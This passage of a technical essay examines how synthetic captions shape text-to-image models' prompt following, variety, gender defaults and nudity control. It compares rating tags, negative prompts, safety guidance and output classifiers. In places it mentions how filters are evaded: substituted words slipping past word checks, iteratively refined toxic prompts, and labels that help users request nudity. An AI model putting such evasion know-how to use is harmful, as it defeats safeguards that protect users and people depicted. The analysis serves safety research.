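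The large gain is partly due to the long test prompts coming from the same captioner as the training captions. The gain was small on the original captions, which were a fairer test. Betker and colleagues concluded that synthetic captions had "no downside", but their score only measures how well each image matches its prompt, not how much the images for one prompt vary. Later researchers found that synthetic captions did reduce this variety.

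Betker and colleagues also compared training mixtures with 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% descriptive synthetic captions. They dropped the 65% mixture midway because it was far behind. Among the other three, a higher share of synthetic captions always scored better, so DALL-E 3 used 95%. It followed prompts much better than DALL-E 2, but a footnote warns against crediting the captions alone, because the finished model had many other improvements that they couldn't test separately.

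For RECAP, Segalis and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on a mixture of short and long synthetic captions. As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on the same images with their alt text. Human raters judged images generated from 200 COCO prompts and accepted only those that followed the prompt and had no major deformities.

| Model | FID (lower is better) | Images accepted by raters |
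|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 17.87 | 29.25% |
| Fine-tuned on alt text | 17.53 | 33.4% |
| Fine-tuned on synthetic captions | 14.84 | 48.06% |

The raters' score rose by 19 percentage points. Extra training on alt text accounts for about 4 of those points, which leaves about 15 for the captions. The two columns describe different versions of RECAP. The version that people rated had trained four times as long as the one with the FID of 14.84.

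Short and long captions helped in different ways. With short captions alone, the FID was 14.85, but a detector found the requested objects in 82% of the images, barely more than the original model's 81%. With long captions alone, the FID was slightly worse, at 15.61, but the detector found the objects in 86%. A mixture of short and long captions matched the better result on both measures. Segalis and colleagues suggest that short captions improve the FID because they resemble the COCO prompts used in the test, while long ones give the model more information about each image.

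They also trained the text encoder, which Stable Diffusion normally keeps frozen. When they updated only the image network, the detector found the objects in 84% of the images, two percentage points less than when they updated both. Keeping the encoder frozen may therefore lose some of the benefit of new captions.

The captions don't have to be long to help. In *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2024) trained a model with Stable Diffusion 2's design on 250 million images, once with alt text alone and once with a generic synthetic caption replacing the alt text half the time. With the synthetic captions, a score for whether each picture contained what the prompt described, measured using a visual question-answering model, rose from 0.810 to 0.835. A score that predicts human preference rose from 0.345 to 0.524, though the FID worsened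 from 17.9 to 18.9.

Re-LAION-Caption 19M tested whether dense captions work better when their sentences follow a fixed order. Merchant and colleagues compared their four-part captions with the same captions after shuffling the sentences, so both sets contained the same information. Keeping the order fixed raised the alignment score of PixArt-Σ from 0.856 to 0.863 and that of Stable Diffusion 2 from 0.812 to 0.828. In shorter training runs the difference was 0.002 or less. A consistent order may help a little, but the experiment didn't compare dense captions with alt text, though it is sometimes taken as further evidence for dense captions.

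### Length and information

A longer caption can repeat itself or elaborate on what it has already mentioned. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a caption's length from the amount of information in it. The researchers gave five open image models increasingly long prose descriptions and had a model judge the results. All five did worse with the longest descriptions than with the shortest. A model they trained on prose captions of the same range of lengths improved slightly as the descriptions got longer, then levelled off.

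Captions that divided the information into labelled fields, such as each object's attributes and position, kept improving the images as they grew longer. To measure how much a caption reveals about an image, Chen and colleagues used

GPG(y, I) = Σ_t m_t [log p(y_t | I, y_1, …, y_{t−1}) − log p(y_t | y_1, …, y_{t−1})]

Here I is the image, y is the caption and y_t is its t-th token. The probabilities p come from a fixed model that takes images and text as input, and m_t is 1 for tokens that carry content and 0 for the rest. A token adds a lot to the sum if the model can predict it from the image but not from the preceding words alone. Across 15 sets of captions, the text-to-image model's final training error fell roughly linearly as this measure rose.

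As with redrawing an image from its caption, mentioning ordinary clothes adds little to a caption's score on this measure, because the model can often guess them without seeing the image. A developer who chose captions by this measure alone could end up with captions that leave out ordinary clothes.

### Changing only the captions

Brack, Katakol and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough comparison of captions in *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*. They started every run from Stable Diffusion 1.1 and went through the same million LAION images four times in the same order, varying only the captions. They used the original alt text and three sets of dense captions, written by LLaVA-Next 7B, LLaVA-Next 34B and InternVL2-76B (the numbers before "B" are billions of parameters). They limited the dense captions to 60 words to fit Stable Diffusion's text encoder.

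The test used 1,085 short prompts and three longer versions of each, written by GPT-4o. One short prompt was for a yellow book and a red vase. In the longest version, the book had a leather cover with gold embossing and the vase stood on a polished table in a library. Each model generated ten images per prompt, for a total of more than 43,000 images per model.

Captions from stronger captioners produced models that followed prompts better. The LLaVA captions improved results on long prompts, but on the shortest prompts they made the model worse than it had been before the extra training. InternVL2's captions helped at every prompt length. On a separate benchmark, where another model judged whether each image matched its prompt, the image model's average score was 0.658 after training on InternVL2's captions and 0.602 after training on alt text.

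The choice of captioner also mattered for i1. Zeng and colleagues compared five Qwen models of different sizes and generations. Brack and colleagues attribute the effect to accuracy, since weaker captioners invent more details and so pair words with the wrong things.

The model trained on alt text made the best-looking images according to an automatic aesthetics score, even though every model had trained on the same pictures. Brack and colleagues hypothesize that a small model has to divide its capacity between looks and meaning, so when the captions explain little, it can reduce its training error mostly by learning what attractive pictures look like. They suggest that a larger model might face less of a trade-off, but they didn't test one.

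### Bland images from short prompts

Dense captions hurt results most on the shortest prompts. The model trained on InternVL2's dense captions often produced plain grey backgrounds for these prompts. Its images for the same prompt, such as "fog rolling into New York City", also looked more alike than those from the model trained on alt text. Brack and colleagues confirmed this with LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look.

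They attribute the blandness to how complete the captions are. If nearly every training caption describes the background, a prompt that doesn't mention one is unlike the training captions, and the model produces the most generic background.

The formula for the default suggests a more specific reason for the grey. A captioner can describe a library or a mountain range at length, but an empty grey wall has little to describe. The few dense captions that don't mention a background would then mostly belong to pictures with nothing behind the subject, and the text-to-image model would learn to draw an empty background when the text doesn't describe one. Nobody seems to have checked this, but it would be easy to count how often InternVL2 left out plain backgrounds compared with detailed ones.

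Varying caption length removed most of the drawbacks of dense captions. Brack and colleagues trained models on InternVL2 captions limited to 5, 20, 40 or 60 words, and another on captions of random length. The random-length model followed prompts at least as well as any fixed-length model on their own test. It also closed much of the gap in aesthetics and reduced the loss of variety. It scored 0.650 on the separate benchmark, slightly below the 0.658 for dense captions. Brack and colleagues recommend lengths from 5 to 50 words on the project page for *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*.

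Other ways of varying the captions helped less. Making the captioner's word choice more random slightly improved the generated images' looks and variety. Using a different caption on each pass through the training images gave no clear benefit. Brack and colleagues also asked the captioner to write as one of 20 characters, including a chef, a detective and a fashion designer who describes garments and their fit. A model trained on those captions followed prompts less well than one trained on ordinary dense captions. They didn't test whether the fashion designer's captions gave better control over clothes.

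Zeng and colleagues measured the problem with short prompts more directly. They trained models on different mixtures of one-sentence and one-paragraph captions, and tested them on GenEval, a benchmark of short prompts that specify particular objects, counts, colours and positions. They then tried lengthening the prompts, either by repeating each one 12 times or by having a language model rewrite it as a paragraph.

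| Long captions in training | Original prompts | Repeated 12 times | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.73 |

The model trained only on long captions scored 0.17 on the original prompts and 0.49 when each prompt was repeated 12 times. Repetition adds no information, so a large part of the failure must have come from the model not having learned to respond to such short prompts, rather than from an inability to draw what they described.

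Zeng and colleagues trained i1 only on long captions and rewrote every short prompt. Their table doesn't quite justify leaving out short captions. A model trained on 60% long captions scored the same 0.73 on rewritten prompts as one trained only on long captions, and more than twice as high on the original prompts. A mixture therefore looks like the safer choice for a model that people will download and run without a rewriter. Segalis and colleagues also got their best results from a mixture. But GenEval measures only whether a model draws what the prompt names, not how the mixture affects variety or defaults.

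### Gender in the images and in the captions

Brack and colleagues also tested whether captions change the default gender of the people a model generates. They generated 100 images for each of 150 occupations and used a classifier to label the people as male or female. In the million training images, 68% of the people in these occupations were male. Before the extra training, 52% of the people Stable Diffusion 1.1 generated were male.

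| Training captions | Male share in the captions | Male share in the generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Original alt text | 41% | 62% |
| Dense captions | 68% | 70% |
| Random-length captions | 67% | 70% |

With dense or random-length captions, the gender ratio of the generated images was close to that of the training images. This fits the prediction that a model's defaults match its training images when the captions mention each value of an attribute at the same rate. InternVL2's captions had nearly the same gender ratio as the images, so it apparently mentioned gender at similar rates for men and women.

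The alt text result fits the prediction badly. Captions can be 41% male when the images are 68% male only if they state gender about three times as often for women as for men. This is approximate because it treats the averages as if they described a single occupation. Captions that don't state a gender would then belong mostly to pictures of men. For example, if alt text stated gender for 60% of the women and 20% of the men, 81% of the people whose captions left it out would be male. The formula therefore predicts a default above 68% male, but the model's was 62%.

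Brack and colleagues suggest that the alt text model shifted less because its captions mentioned men less often. On that view, a model copies the gender ratio of the words in its captions. This would explain why the alt text model drew less than 68% men, but not why it drew 62% when men made up only 41% of the captions.

The short training may have distorted the result. Four passes through a million images, in batches of 2,048, come to about 2,000 training steps. The model started from a default of 52% and may still have been moving towards a figure above 68% when training ended. The model trained on dense captions completed its shift in the same number of steps, so this explanation only works if a model learns more slowly from alt text. That is plausible for text so noisy, but the experiment can't confirm it.

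Two checks could settle the question. Other researchers could count how often the original alt text and the synthetic captions state gender for men and for women in each occupation. The alt text is public, and Brack and colleagues have released more than 39 million synthetic captions for these images. Researchers could also train the alt text model for longer. A rise in its male share past 68% would support the formula, but if the share stayed near 62%, the formula would be missing something important.

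The averages also hide large errors. According to the supplement to *How to Train your Text-to-Image Model*, fewer than 30% of the psychologists in the training images and captions were male, but about 80% of those in the generated images were. Psychologists were rare in the data, so the model may have learned little about them from the extra training. Brack and colleagues conclude that the output can't be predicted from the images alone or the captions alone, and that pretrained parts such as the text encoder probably also affect it.

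Brack and colleagues' dense captions raised the male share of the model's output from 52% to 70%. Dense captions bring a model's defaults closer to its training images, which is an improvement only if those images have the mixture the developer wants. For nudity, equal mention rates would move the default towards the share of nude images in the data. Brack and colleagues couldn't test this because they had removed sexual images before training.

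### Prompt rewriting

Few users type a paragraph, so developers often use a language model to expand short prompts into the kind of description that the image model trained on. Betker and colleagues used GPT-4 for this with DALL-E 3, where rewriting prompts is also a safety measure. They instructed GPT-4 to write descriptions of 15 to 80 words.

Rewriting a user's prompt helps most when the image model has trained on long captions. Betker and colleagues tested three models on DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, and used a version of GPT-4 to judge how well each image matched the original prompt.

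| Model | Correct with original prompts | Correct with rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

DALL-E 3 gained about 11 points and the other two about 4. These models differ in many ways besides their captions, but Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied only the captions. Rewriting raised the GenEval score from 0.17 to 0.73 for the model trained on long captions and from 0.47 to 0.60 for the one trained on short captions.

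A prompt rewriter has to invent whatever the user left out. One of the examples that Betker and colleagues gave GPT-4 starts from a request for a frog playing dominoes. The expanded version adds a jacket and jeans for the frog and makes its opponent an elderly raccoon. An image model that follows its prompt well will draw these additions along with what the user requested.

The default that a user experiences therefore has two sources. Let s_a be the share of rewritten prompts that state the value *a* of some attribute, and let u be the share that still leave the attribute open. Let d_a be the share of images showing *a* when the image model receives one of those open prompts. If the image model always draws what the rewritten prompt states, then

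P(a) = s_a + u · d_a

As an invented example, suppose that 90% of the rewritten prompts for "a woman on a beach" describe ordinary beach clothes, 10% don't mention clothing, and none mention nudity. If the image model produces nudity for 10% of the prompts that don't mention clothing and for none of the others, the user sees it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the images. The rewriter reduces the rate from 10% to 1% without changing the image model, so anyone who uses the model without the rewriter still gets the 10% rate.

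Recaptioning strengthens control through prompt rewriting, because the image model follows the details in the rewritten prompt more closely. The rewriter's biases therefore have more effect on the images too. If the rewriter describes most women on beaches as wearing bikinis, a model that follows prompts well will draw bikinis, even if its training images showed a wider range of clothes.

### Assumptions added by the language model

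In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) looked for such habits in gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. They compared four image models that process prompts with a language model and four that use older kinds of text encoder. They gave the models 1,024 prompts, ranging from bare job titles to long descriptions written by a language model, and scored how far the people in the images were from an even mixture. The models with a language model produced more lopsided results at every level of detail, though they also matched the prompts better.

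Those models also differ in training data and size, so the comparison can't show that the language model is responsible. Park and colleagues got better evidence by changing only the system prompt within a model. Language models in image systems usually have this prompt, a standing instruction from the developer on how to treat the user's text. When the researchers removed it, the encoded job titles became less strongly associated with gender.

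They also had the language model turn its encodings of neutral prompts back into words. The text often contained gendered terms that weren't in the prompt, and far fewer appeared without the system prompt. So part of the default can arise before the image network runs, even in a system that doesn't show the user a longer prompt.

Park and colleagues also report that the decoded text and the generated image agreed on demographic attributes 64% of the time, but they don't compare this figure with chance. If 70% of the texts and 70% of the images depicted men, for example, the two would agree on gender 58% of the time even if they were unrelated.

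A developer can change these assumptions without retraining the image model. Park and colleagues' method, FairPro, has the language model write a new system prompt for each request, with instructions to keep whatever the user specified and vary the rest. It made the results less lopsided, and the GenEval score of one model, Qwen-Image, fell only from 0.877 to 0.874. A developer could similarly request a range of ordinary clothes whenever the user hasn't mentioned any, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

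### Variety in recent models

If most developers now train on dense captions, recent models should give narrower results for short prompts. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found this in thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025. They generated 500 images for each of 200 categories of object and animal, using only the category's name as the prompt, then trained an image classifier on them and tested it on real photographs. Classifiers trained on images from newer models tended to do worse, although those models followed prompts better.

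To see why some models' pictures made poor training data, Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated image close by in CLIP's vector space. These models tended to have low coverage, so their images represented only a small part of what the real photographs showed. Coverage rose significantly when they used detailed descriptions as prompts.

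Training on dense captions would produce this result, but other changes could too. Newer models are often larger, and Teotia and colleagues found that larger models' images vary less by default, even as the models get better at drawing what a prompt names. Developers may also favour attractive images when they select training data. Adamkiewicz and colleagues didn't vary the captions used in training, so their results can't separate these causes.

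Each of their detailed prompts described a different real photograph, so the prompts already contained much of the variety of the real world. A rewriter starting from "a dog" has to supply that variety itself.

Ruan and Hsiao (2025) report in *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* that images for the same prompt become more alike as the prompt gets longer, even when it leaves many features open. If an image service rewrites a request once and generates four pictures from the result, all four are likely to share the details the rewrite added and to resemble each other in other ways.

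Rewriting the prompt separately for each image should make the images more varied, but perhaps not by much. *DiverseVAR* (2025) compares prompt rewriting with a method that changes how the image model generates pictures. Rewriting preserved image quality but added much less variety than the other method, and the more specific the user's prompt was, the less room the rewriter had to vary it.

A developer could find the source of a system's clothing default by generating images from one neutral prompt in three ways: without the rewriter, with one rewritten prompt reused for every image, and with a new rewritten prompt for each image. The developer would then record the clothing described in each rewritten prompt and shown in each image. If clothing differs between rewritten prompts but hardly varies among images from the same one, most of the default comes from the rewriter. If nudity appears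 mainly when the rewritten prompt doesn't specify clothing or when the rewriter is off, it comes from the image model, and the developer would need to change the model's training data or check its output.

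## Naming unwanted content so that a model can avoid it

A developer can have the training captions mention nudity wherever an image shows it. This teaches the model words for content the developer wants to avoid, but if the nude images stay in the training set, the model learns to draw them anyway. The captions affect which prompts it draws them for.

### What the argument assumes

The argument for labelling has four steps, and each one can fail.

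1. **The captions state nudity in every image that shows it.** This requires a captioner or detector that recognises nudity in paintings and cartoons as well as photographs, and that names it instead of refusing or writing a euphemism.
2. **The model links nudity to those words.** It needs enough examples, and a text encoder that gives "nude" and "clothed" clearly different vectors.
3. **Prompts without those words produce images without nudity.** If every nude image has a label, the formula for the default gives a nudity rate of zero. But nothing else in the prompt may suggest nudity, and new captions can't change the sexual associations in a frozen text encoder.
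4. **People can use the words to steer the model away from nudity.** The software has to offer a way to do this, and whoever runs the model has to use it.

The first step doesn't have to label every nude image, but the ones it misses matter more when captions often describe clothing. In the invented training set of 100 nude and 900 clothed images, if captions label 95% of the nude images and describe clothing in 80% of the clothed ones, 5 nude images and 180 clothed ones have captions that mention neither. The default share of nudity is then 2.7%.

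### Rating tags

A rating tag is a fixed word in every caption that marks the image as suitable or unsuitable for a general audience. When someone generates an image, the user or the software adds the safe tag to the prompt. The share of nudity among images with the safe tag is

P(nude | safe tag) = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of all images that are nude, r is the share of nude images that get the unsafe tag, and f is the share of clothed images that get it by mistake. With p = 10%, r = 95% and f = 0, the result is 0.6%, compared with 2.7% without the tag. The same 5 nude images have slipped through, but all 900 clothed images now share their tag, instead of only the 180 whose captions leave out clothing.

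Illustrious, an open model for anime-style pictures, uses such a tag. Park, Koh and colleagues (*Illustrious*, 2024) trained it on Danbooru, a collection of over eight million images that volunteers have tagged in detail. Each caption lists the number of people, the characters' names, the rating, general tags, the artist, a quality score and the year.

Developers often drop random tags during training so that a model doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Park, Koh and colleagues found that this occasionally led to provocative images. They then always kept the provocative tags during training, and report that they could prevent such images by using guidance to control those tags or by leaving them out of prompts.

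The formula for the default explains why dropping tags would cause this. If training drops the word "nude" from a fifth of the captions that contain it, 20 of the 100 nude images will have captions that don't mention nudity at any given time, even if a detector labelled every image correctly.

Park, Koh and colleagues add that putting the rating "general" in a prompt gives simple control. Their evaluation covers users' preferences and the likeness of characters, and they don't report how often provocative images appeared before or after these changes. Illustrious is therefore an example of rating tags in use, but not evidence of how well they work. The team also released variants with a further safety adjustment.

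### Measurements from language models

Researchers have measured the effect of such labels more carefully in language models. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues trained small models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of text. They used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" marker.

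The model trained with markers had an average toxicity score of 0.0011 across 4,096 samples, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on the same text without markers. It did about as well on general language tests. Introducing the markers only for the last half or tenth of training worked less well.

The markers didn't fully protect the model against prompts designed to draw out offensive text. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write such prompts and improve them over ten rounds. The replies kept getting more toxic, although they stayed much less toxic than those of the model trained without markers. An image model might likewise draw nudity despite a safe tag if the rest of the prompt strongly suggests it.

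A label can also work as a warning during generation. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a marker that appeared only in harmful text, at random positions making up 5% of its length. During generation, the software keeps several possible continuations and, at each step, discards the half with the highest predicted probability that the marker comes next.

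The researchers then fine-tuned the model on mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training, and tested it with harmful requests. About 8% of the requests succeeded, compared with about 30% for a model given the marker only during fine-tuning. The marker's timing may not explain the whole gap, because the second model had standard pretraining, while the first had also trained on rewritten harmful text, refusals and moral lessons. Those additions alone had lowered the success rate from 38.8% to 20.0%. The marker and the search probably account for most of the further drop to 8%.

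In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced the safety data at the start of training, or after 20% or 60% of it. When the marker was there from the start, steering with it worked best and the model's internal activations separated safe from harmful text most cleanly. With ordinary sampling, which doesn't use the marker, a later start was often safer. Models with an earlier start also saw more safety data in total, so the effects of timing and amount can't be fully separated.

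These results suggest labelling an image model's captions from the start of training instead of adding labels in a short fine-tuning run. Nobody seems to have compared the two approaches with images.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt is a second text box for things the user doesn't want, such as "nudity". Ordinary guidance pushes each generation step away from the noise estimate for an empty text. With a negative prompt, the software pushes away from the estimate for the unwanted content instead:

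ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε(z, c) − w · ε(z, n)

Here n is the encoded negative prompt. As before, z is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt and w is the guidance strength. The user writes "nudity" rather than "no nudity" because the minus sign supplies the negation, so the model only needs to have learned which images the word "nudity" describes.

Schramowski and colleagues tested this on their I2P benchmark of real users' prompts. Their negative prompt was a list of 20 terms, including "violence", "sexual" and "nudity". The share of images that their detectors flagged fell from 39% to 18% overall, and from 35% to 12% in the sexual category.

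A negative prompt also changes parts of the image that have nothing to do with the unwanted content, because it replaces the empty prompt at every point in the image and every denoising step. The result can look quite different from the image made without it. And if a service fills the negative prompt with its own safety terms, users lose a tool they rely on for other purposes.

### Safety guidance

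The method that Schramowski and colleagues propose, safety guidance, keeps the empty text and adds a third noise estimate, for the list of unwanted concepts. It corrects the image only at points where the prompt appears to be leading towards those concepts:

ε̃ = ε(z) + (1 + w) · [ε(z, c) − ε(z) − γ]

γ = μ · [ε(z, s) − ε(z)]

Here s is the encoded list of unwanted concepts, and γ is the correction. Without γ, the first line is ordinary guidance. The bracket in the second line is the direction from the empty text towards the unwanted concepts, so subtracting γ pushes the image the other way. The factor μ sets the strength of the push separately for each number in the latent:

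μ = min(1, k · |ε(z, c) − ε(z, s)|) if ε(z, c) − ε(z, s) < λ, and otherwise μ = 0

The threshold λ determines where the correction applies, and the scale k strengthens it. The published formula has "max" where this one has "min". That must be a slip, because the paper describes capping the factor and says a larger scale would set more values to 1.

The table shows worked examples for two points in the latent, using w = 6.5 and the paper's "strong" values of k = 2,000 and λ = 0.025. The noise estimates are invented.

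| | Point A | Point B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with the empty text | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Estimate with the prompt | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Estimate with the unwanted concepts | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Result of ordinary guidance | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Result with a negative prompt | −0.15 | 1.15 |
| Result with safety guidance | −0.45 | 1.8 |

At point A, the prompt's estimate is 0.1 below the estimate for the unwanted concepts, so μ is 1 and the correction is large. At point B, the prompt's estimate is 0.1 above, so μ is 0 and nothing changes, whereas the negative prompt alters both points.

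The rule for choosing points is fairly crude. If all three estimates at point A were negative instead of positive, the prompt would lead towards the unwanted concepts just as much, but the difference would be +0.1 and the correction wouldn't apply.

Two more settings control the timing and strength of the correction. A warm-up period skips the correction for the first few steps so that the overall composition can form. Momentum adds a running average of earlier corrections, which strengthens the correction wherever it keeps pointing in the same direction. The paper gives four combinations of settings, from weak to maximum.

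| Method | Flagged images, all categories | Flagged images, sexual category |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 39% | 35% |
| Negative prompt | 18% | 12% |
| Safety guidance, weak | 29% | 23% |
| Safety guidance, medium | 19% | 14% |
| Safety guidance, strong | 13% | 9% |
| Safety guidance, maximum | 9% | 6% |

In these figures, the medium setting does about as well as a negative prompt, and only the two stronger settings do better. The true rates at the maximum setting may be lower than measured, since the detectors' false positive rate is also about 9%. For nude images, the medium setting tended to add something like a bikini, while the stronger settings added more clothing, up to a dress. In the country-body test, the strong setting reduced average nudity from 35% to about 9%, though countries with high rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

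Image quality fell modestly, with FID worsening from 14.4 to 18.8 at the maximum setting. People rated the corrected image as equal or better about 63% of the time. That figure includes ties, so it doesn't establish the slight preference for safety guidance that Schramowski and colleagues infer from it.

These results support steering a model away from unwanted content by naming it, but they don't show that better captions improve the steering. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from alt text and still linked "nudity" to nude images well enough for safety guidance to work. More complete captions should make that link more precise, especially for partial nudity and artistic images. Testing this would require running safety guidance on two models trained on the same images with different captions.

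More recent methods build the steering into the model's weights. Kumar and colleagues describe safe and unsafe content in words and take the difference between the average CLIP vectors of the two sets of descriptions. They then train the model further, shifting the vectors of unsafe prompts in the safe direction and rewarding images that match the shifted vectors. Detections of nudity fell from 646 to 15, and the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07%. This method also depends on names for unwanted content, although here CLIP must have learned them.

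### Writing "no nudity" in the prompt

Many users would write "no nudity" in the ordinary prompt. This requires the model to have learned what "no" means, but its training captions contain few examples, since only about 0.1% of LAION captions describe something as absent. Dense captions don't necessarily help, because captioners mostly describe what is in the image.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that current generators still struggle with negation. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo et al., 2026) tested eleven model configurations on 4,800 prompts, comparing requests such as "a red cup" with "a non-red cup". The cup had to appear in both cases, so a model couldn't pass by leaving it out. Nine of the eleven did worse on a single negated statement than on a single positive one. For colours, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%. For 41.5% of the failed statements across the whole benchmark,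 the image showed exactly what the prompt had ruled out.

The colour result suggests that naming something to exclude it can make it more likely to appear. A model that ignored the colour word would draw some cups red, but it would usually pass. The models failed about two-thirds of the time, so the "red" in "non-red" probably made red cups more likely. Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test prompts that leave the colour out, which would show whether it did. If the same thing happens with nudity, writing "no nudity" in a prompt could be worse than not mentioning it.

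Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, compared pairs of images made from a positive prompt and its negated version. In a study of two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512, people still saw the negated thing in 87.3% of the images that should have lacked it. The researchers also scored six generators automatically:

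sensitivity = R⁺ − R⁻

R⁺ is how strongly the thing appears with the positive prompt, and R⁻ is how strongly it appears with the negated one. A model that always omitted the thing when the prompt negated it would score 1. The three open models scored at most 0.038, while GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09. These scores somewhat overstate the failure. People judged the thing largely gone in 8.2% of a representative sample, while the automatic method put the figure at 1.0%.

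The open models did best when the prompt used an ordinary word for the opposite, such as "dirty" for "not clean", and worst with phrases like "no streetlights". For images of clothed people, "wearing a coat and trousers" should therefore work better than "not naked". Rating tags have the same advantage, because "general" is a positive term for an image without nudity, and the model was trained on millions of images with that tag.

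A better text encoder may not be enough to fix negation. When Elfatairy and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version of CLIP trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs used different guidance scales, so the comparison isn't exact. They conclude that image models probably need to be trained on examples of negation. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) instead adjusts the text embeddings, and it includes examples from several Stable Diffusion and FLUX models. One prompt in its user study, "A shirt with no sleeves", is close to what control over clothing would require.

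Captions could supply examples of negation by stating absences that matter, such as "no shirt" for a bare-chested man. Adding "no nudity" to every picture of a clothed person would be less useful, because the model could learn the phrase as a unit, like another rating tag, without learning what "no" means elsewhere.

### Labels also help people request nudity

A model that has learned a word for nudity can draw nudity for anyone who types the word, and complete labels probably make it better at this. In the experiment with videos of moving letters, complete captions made a model better at drawing requested colours, and there is no obvious reason why nudity would be different. Labels that help most users avoid sexual images could therefore help others make them, including images of real people who haven't consented.

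A company that runs a text-to-image model on its own servers can add the safe tag to every prompt and apply safety guidance without giving users a choice. Once it publishes the weights, whoever runs the model chooses the tag. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that someone could adapt their method to produce mainly inappropriate images.

Detailed labels increase the risk. Wagner and Cetinic extracted 35,559 different tags from Danbooru, the source of Illustrious's captions. That many tags let users make very specific requests, but a user who only wants to avoid nudity needs very few.

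The main reply to this objection is that leaving nudity out of the captions doesn't remove it from the model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 learned from patchy alt text, but it still drew nudity for prompts that didn't mention it. It had also learned the word well enough for safety guidance to work. A model trained on captions that omit nudity can therefore still produce it, whether or not people ask for it.

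This reply is a convincing argument for labelling unwanted content rather than leaving it out of the captions, if the images stay in the training set. It doesn't show that labelling is better than removing the images, and it leaves open the objection that labels help the model produce such content more reliably on request. That objection matters less for a hosted service, because the company controls the prompt. With open weights, labels protect users from nudity they didn't ask for but don't stop someone who wants it.

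A developer can limit the harm by using less detailed captions for training than for checking. Captions that name each uncovered part of the body help people find euphemisms and omissions. Before training, a script could replace those details with a few broad terms, such as "partly nude" and "fully nude", and add the rating tag. The model would still learn names for what it should avoid, but fewer words for requesting it in detail.

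## Recaptioning compared with filtering and output checks

Besides recaptioning, a developer can remove sexual images from the training data or check each generated image before the user sees it. OpenAI used both measures alongside dense captions for DALL-E 3 in 2023, and its tests of an early version suggest which problems the captions didn't solve.

### Suggestive images from an early DALL-E 3

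OpenAI trained DALL-E 3 on captions that were 95% synthetic and tried to remove the most explicit images from its training data. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), an early version still occasionally drew suggestive images for harmless prompts, such as descriptions of someone having a picnic in a park, a woman with her mouth wide open in shock, or two men chasing a woman. The problem affected men too, but it was more noticeable with women.

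None of these prompts mentions clothing. As in the country-body experiment, the cause could be omission or association, perhaps between phrases like "wide-open mouth" and sexual images. OpenAI didn't publish the counts needed to distinguish the two. Even a caption that names every garment can miss what makes a picture suggestive, such as the pose, the camera angle or how tightly the clothes fit.

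Dense captions evidently don't prevent unrequested suggestive images. The captions may have made such images rarer, but OpenAI didn't report results for a comparison version trained on alt text. OpenAI had also loosened its broad filters for sexual and violent images since DALL-E 2, relying more on narrow filters for material such as graphic sexual content. A larger number of mildly suggestive pictures therefore probably stayed in the training set, which could have offset some of the captions' benefit.

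### The measures OpenAI added

In the finished system, ChatGPT either refuses a request or rewrites the prompt, partly to make it comply with OpenAI's rules. Other software checks the user's messages and looks for blocked words. Word checks miss requests that substitute harmless words, such as "red liquid" for "blood". Rewriting can also change what the user asked for. For example, after OpenAI made ChatGPT describe people more diversely, ChatGPT added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to a prompt about tiny potato kings.

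A classifier then checks the finished image. A frozen CLIP image encoder processes the image, and a small network uses the output to score how suggestive the image is. OpenAI first labelled the classifier's training images by running a text filter on their prompts, but some flagged prompts had produced harmless pictures. OpenAI corrected the labels with an image-scoring service from Microsoft. It also pasted suggestive pictures over a fifth of the area of harmless ones, to teach the classifier to notice small details. Of 64 difficult images, the classifier caught 1 before these changes and 50 after them.

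On a broader test set, the final classifier caught 88.1% of the suggestive images and wrongly flagged 10.4% of the others. If 200 of every 10,000 images were suggestive, at those rates it would catch about 176 of them and also flag about 1,020 harmless ones, so blocking every flagged image would annoy many users.

OpenAI's system can instead generate a flagged image again, using the classifier to steer it. OpenAI doesn't give its exact formula, but the standard form of this method, called classifier guidance, would be

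ε̃ = ε(z, c) + s · σ · ∇ log P(suggestive | z)

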